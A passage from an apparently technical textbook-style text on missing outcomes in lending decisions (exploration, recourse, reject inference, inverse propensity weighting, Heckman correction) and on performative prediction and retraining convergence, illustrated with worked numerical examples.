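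*V*(*n*, *p̂*) = max{0, *p̂* − *c* + γ × E[*V* after one more outcome]},

where E means the expected value. The lender should make the loan if the second expression is positive. Since it can stop whenever the results are bad, an early loan is worth more than its own expected profit. The best cutoff therefore starts below *c* and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, characterises how fast it rises and also considers applicants with different features.

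Suppose *c* is 0.8 and the lender initially thinks every repayment rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Its estimate is 0.5, so the first loan loses 0.3 on average. One plan is to stop at the first default among the first four loans and, if there is none, to keep lending forever. The four-loan trial costs about 0.38 on average. All four borrowers repay with probability 1/5, which raises the estimate to 5/6, and each later loan then earns 0.033 on average. If γ is 0.99, those later loans add 0.64 to the plan's expected value at the start, for a net gain of 0.26. If γ is 0.95, no plan makes money on average, and the lender should refuse everyone.

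This disadvantages small groups. If a group supplies 15% of applicants, the lender waits longer between members, so a γ of 0.99 per applicant becomes about 0.94 per group member. A lender with the same initial belief should therefore make trial loans to the group if it is the whole market, but refuse it outright if it is a minority.

Once the lender stops lending, it never starts again. But Wei shows that a lender should always leave applicants some chance of approval if it doesn't discount the future and cares only about its average reward over an unlimited time.

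### Telling applicants what to change

Recourse gives refused applicants a more active role. The lender looks for the easiest change in an applicant's features that would get the loan approved, such as adding $500 to savings, and excludes impossible or unrealistic changes. An applicant who makes the change and reapplies gets the loan, and the lender gets a record from a group it had never approved.

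In the scenario in the table, recourse raised the group's approval rate much more than random approval did. The advice also reduced applicants' chance of a bad outcome by about 22%. In a scenario where applicants could change their scores without changing their chance of repaying, the reduction was only 3%, and in another scenario the changes made bad outcomes about 32% more likely. A lender seldom knows which features affect repayment. The simulations also assume that every refused applicant follows the advice, which favors recourse.

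This kind of exploration puts the burden on the applicants. If the model wrongly penalises their group, they have to improve their finances enough to outweigh the lender's mistake, and sometimes they can't. When Chien and colleagues lowered the maximum value of one feature from 1.5 to 1, no permitted change could offset the penalty, and the lender kept refusing the group. Combining recourse with random approval gives such people another way to be approved, and it produced the highest approval rate for the group in most of the scenarios.

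Applicants may also do what the old model required, only to find that the retrained model requires something else. In the table's scenario, about 20% of the recommended changes no longer met the new model's requirements. In *Learning through Recourse under Censoring*, Chien, Ustun and Roberts describe a method for updating a model while guaranteeing approval to earlier applicants who followed the advice. The guarantee moves some of the risk back to the lender, which has to approve people its latest model might refuse.

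### Measuring fairness without the missing outcomes

A lender may want to check whether it treats two groups equally, for instance by comparing the share of creditworthy applicants it approves in each. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the lender can't make this comparison using only data from approved loans. Suppose each group has 100 creditworthy applicants, and the lender approves 90 from one group and 30 from the other. Repayments are recorded only for approved applicants, so the approval rate in that data is 100% for both groups and the measured gap is zero.

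Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions introduces new errors. If a lender refuses 80% of a group and predicts a repayment rate for those people that is 20 points too low, its estimate for the whole group is 16 points too low. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore built a learning method, SELLF, that penalises a policy when the people it refuses differ too much from those that it or earlier policies approved, because predictions are least reliable for such people. The penalty pushes the lender to approve some riskier applicants.

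They tested SELLF in a lending simulation where a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. A method optimised only for profit left a gap of 0.38 between the groups' approval rates for creditworthy applicants. Three methods that measured fairness on approved loans left similar gaps, of 0.30 to 0.41. SELLF cut the gap to 0.05 or less, but the lender lost about 60% of its profit. A version that refused anyone with less than a 25% chance of approval, and randomised only among the rest, met the same target, and the lender lost about half its profit. In a simulation of school admissions, no method met the target, not even one with data on every outcome.

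In their paper on retraining, Valdrighi and colleagues suggest an alternative for lenders that want to keep a fixed cutoff. The lender assumes a limit on how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants, which gives a range for each refused person's chance. If the nearest approved applicants repay 60% of the time and the assumption allows a difference of 15 points, the range is 45% to 75%. The lender then fits its model to guard against the worst case within these ranges.

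In a lending simulation, this method performed almost as well as retraining on everyone's outcomes, even when the assumed limit was wrong by half in either direction. But the lender can't learn the limit from approved loans alone, because repayment might drop sharply just below the cutoff. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated the limit from a small number of applicants approved at random.

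## Correcting self-selected records by statistics

Trial loans cost a lender money and can damage a borrower's credit record, so lenders have long tried to correct their data by calculation instead. How well this works depends on why the outcomes are missing.

### Reasons for a missing outcome

Statisticians distinguish three cases. Let *x* be what the lender has on file about an applicant, let *y* be the outcome, and let *a* be 1 if the lender approves the loan. Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if everyone has the same chance of approval, as in a lottery. They are *missing at random* if the chance depends on the file but, among people with identical files, not on whether they would repay:

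P(*a* = 1 | *x*, *y*) = P(*a* = 1 | *x*).

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because a fixed scorecard meets this condition without any randomness. If the condition fails, outcomes are *missing not at random*, meaning that something outside the file affected the decision and is also related to repayment. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who refuse an applicant with a good score because of a court judgment that isn't in the model's data. This can also happen when a lender stops using a feature that an earlier scorecard relied on, for instance after a change in privacy law.

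When outcomes are missing at random, a lender can use approved applicants to estimate how refused applicants with the same file would have repaid. A model that predicts repayment from the file may then need no correction, as long as it has the right form and the lender has approved some people with every kind of file. The lender can't tell from its records whether outcomes are missing at random, because testing this would require the refused applicants' outcomes.

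### Weighting the records

A *propensity* is the probability that the system took a given action in a given case. Suppose a lender chooses by lottery, with better odds for applicants with strong files:

| File | Applicants | Chance of approval | Loans | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 80% | 400 | 360 |
| Weak | 500 | 20% | 100 | 60 |

Of its 500 borrowers, 84% repaid. That figure is too high for the whole population, because strong files are overrepresented among the loans. *Inverse propensity weighting* corrects for this by multiplying each recorded result *rᵢ* by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's:

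estimated result per applicant = (1/*n*) × Σ *rᵢ* × π_new(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*)/π_old(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*),

where *n* is the number of applicants. Here *r* is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 otherwise. If the new policy is to approve everyone, each strong borrower gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each weak one 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is 360 × 1.25 + 60 × 5 = 750 repaid loans per 1,000 applicants, which is correct. If the new policy approves every strong applicant and half of the weak ones, the weak borrowers' weight falls to 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the estimate is 600 repaid loans out of 750.

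The weights grow quickly as the old probability shrinks. If the lender had approved only 1% of weak applicants, it would have five such loans, each with a weight of 100 when estimating what would happen if it approved everyone. If one of those five borrowers defaulted instead of repaying, the estimated repayment rate would fall by ten percentage points. A common measure of this loss of precision is the *effective sample size*, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is a record's weight. The 500 loans in the table have an effective sample size of 320. With a 1% approval rate for weak applicants, the lender's 405 loans would have an effective sample size of about 20.

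If the old probability was zero, there is no record to weight, but the formula still produces an estimate, with no sign that data are missing. If weak applicants had received no loans, it would put the repayment rate at 45%, as if all of them would default. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n* would give 90%, as if they repaid as often as strong applicants. The true rate is 75%, which can't be estimated from the records alone.

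Real lending data can come close to this. Bücker (*The price of a weak shadow variable*, 2026) reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had approved 4,000 of them. One approved applicant had an estimated approval chance of only 0.33%, the largest weight was 307, and the effective sample size was 342. The bank had approved 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. Leaving out the new customers raised the effective sample size to about 1,950, but the bank knew least about those customers.

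A lender with a strict cutoff is in a worse position, because its true approval propensities are all zero or one. A fitted approval model may still give values in between, but these reflect the imprecision of the fit, not a real chance that the lender would have approved a refused applicant.

### Combining weights with predictions

A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a prediction for everyone and uses the weighted records to correct it. If *m*(*x*) is the predicted chance of repayment and *p*(*x*) the propensity of approval, each applicant contributes

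*m*(*x*) + (*a*/*p*(*x*)) × (*y* − *m*(*x*)).

For a refused applicant, *a* is zero and only the prediction counts. Suppose the lender in the table predicts that 70% of the 500 weak applicants, or 350, would repay. It expected 70 repayments from its 100 weak borrowers but got 60. Each of the 10 repayments in this shortfall has a weight of 5, so the estimate falls by 50 to the correct figure of 300.

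The method also works if the prediction is right and the propensity is wrong. With a correct prediction of 60%, the errors among borrowers average zero, and they still average zero when multiplied by the wrong weight. If both are wrong, with the lender predicting 70% and believing that it approved 25% of weak applicants, the estimate is 310. With no weak borrowers, the estimate stays at 350 because there are no prediction errors to correct it with.

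### Correcting for unrecorded reasons

Both methods assume that the decision depended only on what is in the file. That assumption fails when a loan officer, like the judge in the bail example, has seen something the file doesn't record. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, treat this as an omitted-variable problem. Borrowers approved despite weak files probably had something unrecorded in their favour.

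In 1979, the economist James Heckman proposed fitting one equation for approval and another for the outcome, and allowing the unrecorded influences on the two to be correlated. If the unrecorded influence on approval follows a bell curve, its average among approved applicants depends on how likely their approval was. Among approved applicants whose files gave them a 90% chance, the average is about 0.2 standard deviations above that of all applicants. Among those with a 10% chance, it is about 1.75 above. Heckman's method adds this average to the outcome equation as an extra variable, and its coefficient shows how strongly the unrecorded influence on approval is related to the outcome.

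The correction assumes a bell curve, and it works best with a variable that affects approval but not repayment. Other methods use a *shadow variable*, which predicts the outcome but does not itself affect whether the outcome is recorded. *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) suggests the original price of a house as a shadow variable when some owners don't report its current value.

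Lenders will rarely find a shadow variable. Bücker proved that if a scorecard makes the best possible use of an applicant's characteristics, any characteristic that helps it predict default also affects approval. A shadow variable would have to help predict default in a way that the scorecard cannot represent. An earlier analysis of the German bank, co-authored by Bücker, had used the number of months at the current address, which turned out to be almost useless for predicting repayment. The analysis estimated that a good risk had 939 times the odds of approval of a bad risk with the same file. Bücker calculated that the data are compatible with any ratio from 1.6 to about 630,000. In a second dataset, of 1.8 million applications to the American platform LendingClub, all six characteristics he tested affected approval.

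Outside information might make up for the missing data. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses language models' output as a shadow variable for missing customer ratings. In tests with simulated missing ratings, this narrowed the range of possible answers by about 89%. A lender would need a similar measurement that predicts repayment and isn't already used in its scorecard.

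Without such a variable, a lender can assume a limit on the unrecorded influence and check which conclusions still hold. Bücker did this for nine features that seemed to predict default among the German bank's existing customers. He assumed that a good risk was at most 1.65 times as likely to get approval as a bad risk with the same file. Only one of the nine, the lowest group of credit-bureau ratings, still had an effect whose direction was clear at the 95% level.

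### Assigning outcomes to refused applicants

Lenders more often use *reject inference*, which assigns outcomes to refused applicants and adds them to the training data. The crudest version labels them all as defaults. *Hard cutoff augmentation* scores them with a model trained on approved loans and labels those above a chosen risk as defaults. *Parcelling* groups applicants into score bands and randomly labels the refused applicants in each band, usually with a higher default rate than that of the band's approved borrowers. If 20% of the approved borrowers in a band defaulted and the lender assumes that refused applicants are one and a half times as risky, it labels 30% of the refused applicants in that band as defaults.

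Labels from the lender's own model contain no new evidence about repayment. In the ten-loan example, the lender believed that a wrongly refused segment repaid about 68% of the time, but the true rate was 90%. If it labelled 1,000 refused applicants from that segment at its estimated rate, it would add about 320 invented defaults to ten real loans, and the mistaken estimate would seem to rest on a large sample. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes a continuing dispute over whether any benefit from such methods reflects chance or a moderate real gain.

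### A test on randomly approved loans

Most studies of reject inference could test their models only on approved loans. Kozodoi and colleagues had better data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Monedo had approved 39,579 applications by score, refused 18,047, and approved another 1,967 at random without scoring them. Of the loans approved by score, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

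They began with a simulation in which a lender receives 100 applications a round for 500 rounds, approves the 15% that look safest, and retrains its model on the results. In the population, 70% of applicants are bad risks. The main measure is the share of bad loans among the 20–40% of applicants that a model rates safest. When the lender tested its model on approved loans, this share appeared to be 1.4%, but on a representative sample it was about 21%. As in the simulations by Chien and colleagues, the test data left out many of the people the model was wrong about.

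Training only on approved loans also made the model itself worse. Its bad-loan rate was about six percentage points higher than that of a model trained on everyone's outcomes. A new labelling method, *bias-aware self-learning*, closed about a quarter of this gap.

The method first discards the refused applicants who least resemble approved ones. It then scores a random part of the rest with a simple logistic regression and labels only those with the most extreme scores. In the Monedo experiment, it labeled the safest 1% as repayers and the riskiest 2% as defaulters. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats until estimated performance stops improving, for at most five rounds.

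Kozodoi and colleagues compared this method with standard corrections on Monedo's random loans. AUC is again the chance that a model rates a random repayer as safer than a random defaulter.

| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among those rated safest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaults | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman-type model (bivariate probit) | 0.744 | 30.2% |
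| Labels from credit-bureau ratings | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman's two-step method | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Inverse weighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Several standard corrections did worse than ignoring refused applicants, and the best of them barely helped. The new method gave a consistent but modest gain, which labelling more people would probably not have increased. In simulations in the appendix of *Fighting Sampling Bias*, labelling about 9% of refused applicants gave the best results on most measures. Labelling all of them made the training data resemble the population, but the harm from wrong labels outweighed that benefit.

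The Heckman model may still be useful elsewhere, despite its poor results. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so unrecorded reasons could have had little influence on them. In the simulation, the Heckman model beat the new method once staff overrode more than about 20% of the scorecard's decisions.

### Measuring performance

Kozodoi and colleagues also proposed *Bayesian evaluation*, a way to estimate how well a model will perform on all applicants. It assigns each refused applicant a prior probability of default, usually from the score the lender used at the time, and uses that probability to draw at random whether the applicant defaults. It then calculates the model's performance on approved and refused applicants together, and repeats the draw and the calculation until the average performance stabilizes.

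Suppose a new scorecard would approve 100 past applicants. The old one approved 60 of them, of whom 6 defaulted, and gave each of the other 40 a 40% chance of default. The default rate among the approved loans alone is 10%. Bayesian evaluation uses the 40% chance as its prior and adds an average of 16 defaults among the other 40, which raises the estimate to 22%. If half of those 40 would have defaulted, the correct rate is 26%, so the inaccurate prior still gives a much better estimate than leaving them out.

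The next table shows the typical error of each method on Monedo's data, measured against the model's actual performance on the random loans.

| Evaluation method | Error in AUC | Error in bad-loan rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved loans only | 0.123 | 3.6 |
| Inverse weighting | 0.128 | 3.2 |
| Doubly robust | Not available | 11.7 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 |

Weighting did not improve the estimate of AUC and only slightly improved the estimate of the bad-loan rate. The doubly robust method needs a separate result for each loan, so it can't estimate AUC, which compares pairs of borrowers. It also had to use approved loans to predict results for every refused applicant.

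Correction helped evaluation more than training, partly because the error in evaluation was larger. In the simulation, testing on approved loans understated the bad-loan rate by nearly 20 points, while training on them raised the true rate by only six. The two tasks also need different information. A performance estimate averages over many applicants, so wrong labels partly cancel out if the overall default rate is about right. A model in training has to learn which refused applicants would repay, and labels based on existing scores provide little information about that.

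Using assumed loan sizes and interest rates, Kozodoi and colleagues estimated that the labelling method would raise profit by as much as 2.1 cents per dollar lent. They estimated that Bayesian evaluation would raise it by as much as 5.7 cents if the lender used it to decide what share of applicants to approve.

To use the method, a lender must have kept the files of refused applicants, and its test data should have the same mix of approved and refused people as its applications. The prior should also be roughly right on average. In the simulations, the method beat testing on approved loans alone even when the prior was badly distorted. But it can't find a creditworthy group that the prior wrongly treats as risky. For the wrongly refused segment in the ten-loan example, it would draw repayments 68% of the time, so the refusals would look justified.

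### Newer tests

Monedo is a single lender with an unusually high default rate, and later studies have not repeated the test on random approvals at a similar scale. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, compared reject inference methods on LendingClub loans from 2009 to 2012. In most years, the model that ignored refused applicants had the highest AUC, though several methods came within 1% of it. But the AUC covered only approved borrowers, which the Monedo results show can be misleading, so the comparison doesn't settle whether reject inference helps.

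*Deep Heckman for Loan Evaluation* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined Heckman's correction with neural networks and reported better predictions than other methods on peer-to-peer loans. In payment fraud, where a blocked transaction leaves no outcome, *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to write a scoring rule that also covers blocked transactions. Over a four-month test, precision weighted by transaction value was 3.4 points higher on average than when using approved transactions alone. The paper warns against treating the inferred scores as true outcomes, because they can repeat the biases of the old blocking rules.

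Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise a model's measured accuracy while its recall, the share of relevant cases it identifies, collapses. In their experiments, measured accuracy was highest when the lender approved no refused applicants as a test, although such approvals improved the quality of its rejections. Approving 2–5% of them was enough to show how serious the problem was.

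### When randomisation is indispensable

Some changes to a decision rule need no statistical correction. For example, a lender that raises its cutoff on the same score already has outcomes for everyone the stricter rule would approve. To lower the cutoff, it needs outcomes for people it has always refused, and no weighting formula can supply them.

The choice is then between relying on an assumption that can't be tested with the records and making some decisions at random. Randomisation is also the most reliable protection against bias from unrecorded reasons, because a random decision doesn't depend on anything a loan officer noticed. The system should log the probability of each action when it acts, since a later estimate may be wrong, and a small error in a very low probability greatly changes the weight.

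Sometimes the outcomes of rejected cases can be observed without making any decisions at random. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) deals with automated cryptocurrency trading, where a program can follow the market after declining a trade. A lender could similarly look for refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, but these applicants may differ from those who found no other loan.

The number of random approvals a lender needs depends on what it wants to estimate. About 400 are enough to estimate the default rate among all refused applicants to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The same precision for each of 20 segments would take about 8,000. The lender can therefore check its overall estimate fairly cheaply, but finding out which groups it wrongly refuses costs much more.

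## Performative prediction and the limits of retraining

The corrections for missing outcomes assume that a lender's decisions affect which outcomes it sees but don't change the applicants. Some models also change the behaviour of the people they make predictions about. For example, a bank's high interest rate can make default more likely, and drivers can crowd onto a road after a navigation service predicts that it will be fast. When the bank or the navigation service retrains, it fits its new model to behaviour that the old model helped produce.

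Long before machine learning, economists debated whether a forecast that influences its own outcome can be correct. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern wrote in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work, because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. For example, if a party forecast to win a share *p* of the vote then wins 0.3 + 0.5*p*, a forecast of 60% is correct. A correct forecast always exists if the result changes continuously with the forecast.

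### From one forecast to a model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea to models that make separate predictions for many people. Write θ for a model's parameters and *z* for a record, such as an applicant's file and repayment. The *distribution map* gives, for every θ, the distribution *D*(θ) of the records that would result from deploying that model. A loss function measures how badly the model does on one record, and the average loss over *D*(θ) is the *performative risk*:

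PR(θ) = E[loss(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ).

The model appears twice in this formula because it determines both the predictions and the data used to test them. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces.

Retraining is a search for a stable model. In each round, the organisation deploys θₖ, collects records from *D*(θₖ), and chooses as θₖ₊₁ the model with the lowest average loss on those records. If θₖ₊₁ is the same as θₖ, the model is stable. Checking whether a model is optimal is harder, because the records don't show how people would respond to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

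### A seller that settles too low

Suppose a seller that stocks an amount *t* gains *zt* and pays *t*²/2 to buy and store the goods, where *z* is the average strength of demand. If the seller takes *z* as given, the best stock is *t* = *z*. But fuller shelves attract customers, so demand is really

*z* = 1 + *t*/4.

The seller starts with nothing in stock, measures demand, and restocks to match it.

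| Round | Stock | Resulting demand | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.3125 | 0.859 |
| 3 | 1.3125 | 1.328 | 0.882 |
| Limit | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0.889 |
| Best stock | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Profit rises in every round, and the stock settles smoothly at 4/3. The seller then earns 8/9, but a stock of 2 would earn 1. Substituting the formula for demand into the profit gives *t* − *t*²/4, which peaks at *t* = 2. The retraining seller misses this peak because it counts what an extra unit earns at current demand but leaves out the extra demand the unit would create.

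A seller that started with a stock of 2 would lose 11% of its profit by retraining. It would measure demand of 1.5, cut its stock to 1.5, then to 1.375, and end up at 4/3.

### The retraining theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. First, the loss must be *strongly convex* in θ, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. This ensures that any set of data has exactly one best model. Second, the loss must be *smooth*, so that changing a record changes the slope of the loss by at most β times the size of the change. Third, the population's *sensitivity* must be limited, so that if two models are a distance *d* apart, their distributions differ by at most ε*d* in *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the records must move to turn one distribution into the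 other.

If these conditions hold and

εβ/γ < 1,

then each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less.

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ, a distance *d* apart, whose populations differ by at most ε*d*. Let *G*(φ) be the model that retraining produces after φ is deployed. It minimises the average loss on φ's data, so the slope of that loss is zero at *G*(φ). On θ's data, smoothness limits the slope at *G*(φ) to βε*d*. Strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum, so the minimum on θ's data, *G*(θ), lies within βε*d*/γ of *G*(φ).

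Retraining has therefore reduced the gap between the two models from *d* to at most (εβ/γ)*d*. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that shrinks every gap in this way leaves exactly one point unchanged. That point is the stable model, and the gap between it and any other starting model shrinks by at least this factor in every round.

In the stocking example, the loss is *t*²/2 − *zt*, so γ and β are both 1 and ε is 1/4. The distance from 4/3 starts at 4/3 and falls to 1/3, then to 1/12 and 1/48.

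Dropping any of the conditions can stop retraining from converging. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss *y*θ, which is linear in θ and so not strongly convex. θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome *y* equals εθ. When *y* is positive, the best θ is −1. That makes *y* negative, so the best θ at the next retraining is 1. The model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. In another example, the outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. The population's response changes abruptly at one half, and no stable model exists.

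Airline seat control also fits this framework, and the protection level at which a spiral ends is a stable point. But the cost of protecting too many or too few seats rises linearly on either side of demand. This cost is neither strongly convex nor smooth, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

### When the population responds strongly

The seller faces a different problem when demand responds more strongly to stock. If demand is 1 + 1.25*t* when the stock is *t*, each round increases the stock by more than the round before, and a shop with room for 10 units is full after six rounds. In this case, filling the shop happens to be the most profitable choice.

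A small change to the example reverses that. Suppose customers avoid a half-empty shop, so that demand is 1.25*t* − 1, or zero if this is negative. A stock of 4 is stable, but a seller that starts at 3.9, with a profit of about 7.5, cuts its stock to 3.875, then to 3.84, and has none left after 17 rounds. A seller that starts at 4.1 raises its stock until the shop is full and earns 65. If demand instead falls as stock rises, say to 9 − 1.25*t*, the seller overshoots by more each time and ends up alternating between an empty shop and a stock of 9, at which demand is zero.

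Convergence is easier if some people don't respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least a share α of the data is unaffected, the condition becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ < 1. With a response of 1.25, retraining converges if more than a fifth of the customers ignore the stock. An organisation can also force convergence by adding a penalty on large parameters, which raises γ. For the seller whose demand is 1 + 1.25*t*, a penalty of *t*²/2 makes the stock settle at 4/3. The seller's profit is then about 2.7, compared with 85 for a full shop.

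Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model, by retraining or any other procedure, is PPAD-complete in general once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but no known method finds it quickly in every case. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for it would lead to fast methods for all the others. Another such problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone.

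The result holds for a quadratic loss and a linear response, as in the stocking example. A shop with one product can find the stable stock by solving an equation. The problem becomes hard when there are many products, each with a minimum and maximum stock, and their demands depend on one another. For more general responses, Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that if a method can learn only what retraining would produce from each starting model, the number of trials it needs may grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

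These are worst cases, and a particular population may be much easier. With only a few parameters, the proof applies only when the stable model has to be found to extreme precision. Fast methods also exist for effects that barely exceed the threshold. But the result rules out retraining on a cleverer schedule as a general fix.

### The gap between stable and optimal

Under similar conditions on the loss, Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* is the most the loss can change per unit change in a record. If the seller in the first example can stock at most 2 units, *L* is 2 and the limit is 1, while the actual gap is 2/3.

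This limit can be too loose to be useful. Suppose demand is 1 + 0.75*t* and the shop holds 10. Retraining converges because 0.75 is below 1, but it settles at a stock of 4 and a profit of 8, while a full shop would earn 35. The theorem's limit on the gap is 15, which is more than the shop can hold.

Stable and optimal models can also coincide. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues describe a route that normally takes a fixed time on sunny days and longer in rain. A prediction of a slow trip deters some drivers, which speeds up the traffic. If the normal time is 30 minutes, rain adds 10, and each predicted minute above 30 shortens the trip by half a minute, then the stable prediction for a rainy day is about 36.7 minutes. The trip then takes as long as predicted, so the model has zero error and is also optimal.

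When outcomes are partly random, the optimal model may estimate probabilities less accurately than the stable one. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of occurring, and the forecast raises that chance by a tenth of the amount the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 72.2%, and the event then occurs 72.2% of the time. A forecast of 75% has the lowest average squared error, even though the event then occurs only 72.5% of the time. The higher forecast has a lower error because it moves the event's probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

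An organisation can reduce its loss by predicting people better or by making them more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second *steering*, and performative risk counts both as improvements. Whether the people affected would agree depends on the loss. If the airline with the 60-seat flight counted only the cost of protected seats that stayed empty and of high-fare buyers it turned away, a protection level of zero would minimise its loss, because it would then record no high-fare buyers and protect no seats for them. But it would earn 75% less revenue than it could.

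*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives a medical example in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies. When the model is retrained, such deaths count as evidence that its predictions were correct.

### Changed people and hidden outcomes

The performative prediction framework describes populations that change. Missing outcomes are a different problem, which can distort a lender's records even when its applicants stay the same. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants and approves 60, of whom 54 repay. Of the 40 it refuses, 20 would have repaid. Its records show a repayment rate of 90% because they include only the approved applicants, but the rate for all 100 would have been 74%.

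Now suppose the lender approves everyone and charges those 40 a higher interest rate, and only 14 of them repay. The overall repayment rate in the records is 68%. The records are complete and correct, but they don't show how many of the 40 would have repaid at the normal interest rate. To get the data it is missing, the first lender needs to make some loans it would otherwise refuse, while the second needs to vary its interest rates.

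The first lender fits the framework if *D*(θ) is the distribution of recorded outcomes only. A model that wrongly refuses good segments after ten trial loans is then stable, because refitting it on the new records never changes those refusals. But performative risk would cover only approved applicants, so a lender could make it very low by approving only a few people who are certain to repay. To count mistaken refusals, the lender has to measure its loss on all applicants, which requires outcomes it never recorded. Methods that assume the organisation can observe all of *D*(θ) don't supply those outcomes.

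Even without refusals, outcomes can be hard to obtain. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a lender can see applicants' new files after it deploys a model, but can't easily see whether the changes in them affected the applicants' chance of default. It may have to wait several years to find out.

### Deploying less often

An organisation can collect more data before each new deployment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared deploying an updated model after every record (*greedy deployment*) with making many updates between deployments (*lazy deployment*). After *k* greedy deployments, the upper bound on the squared distance from the stable model is proportional to 1/*k*. With lazy deployment, the bound can fall as 1/*k*², provided the organisation collects about *k*^2.2 records before the next deployment.

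To make that distance a hundred times smaller, greedy deployment needs about a hundred times as many deployments and records. Lazy deployment needs only ten times as many deployments but about 1,600 times as many records. In experiments, the greedy method generally did better when people responded weakly to the model, and the lazy method did better when they responded strongly.

Both guarantees require εβ/γ to be below 1, and both methods lead to the stable model, which is 4/3 in the seller's case. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), most research on performative prediction still aims at stability, because finding an optimal model requires much stricter assumptions.

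### Learning how people respond

To reach the best stock, the seller has to learn how demand depends on stock. It may already have enough data after one round, when it has seen demand of 1 with no stock and 1.25 with a stock of 1. A line through these two points gives the correct formula. Ordinary retraining ignores this information because it treats each round's demand as if it did not depend on stock. If demand is noisy, the seller needs many observations at clearly different stock levels, but retraining produces fewer of them as it converges. The same loss of informative data causes incomplete learning in pricing.

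In general, the organisation deploys a range of models, records how people respond to each, fits a distribution map to the results, and finds the model that would do best under that map. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an analysis by Lin and Zrnic that splits the resulting error into two parts. One comes from having limited data and shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The other comes from assuming the wrong form for the map, and more data doesn't remove it.

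The second part can make this approach worse than plain retraining. Suppose demand follows 1 + *t*/4 up to a stock of 1.5 and then stays at 1.375, because the shelves already look full. A seller that has tried only stocks below 1.5 will fit the same line as before, order 2 and earn a profit of 0.75, less than the 0.889 it would earn at the stable stock, though it would discover the error as soon as it measured demand at the new level.

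For models that use many features, the organisation must also record the predictions it made. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proposed treating the prediction as one more input when modelling the outcome. This fails if the prediction is a smooth, fixed function of the other features. A school that always gives the same warning about students with the same file can't tell the effect of the warning from the effect of the file. An organisation can separate the two effects by randomising some predictions or, in some settings, by using predictions that take only a few distinct values.

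### Searching without a model of the response

*Derivative-free methods* try small changes to the deployed model and keep those that improve results. At a stock of 4/3, the seller would predict from its records that stocking 0.1 more would reduce profit from 0.889 to 0.884. If it tries this, profit instead rises to 0.920, because demand rises too. By repeating such tests, the seller can reach a stock of 2 without knowing the formula for demand.

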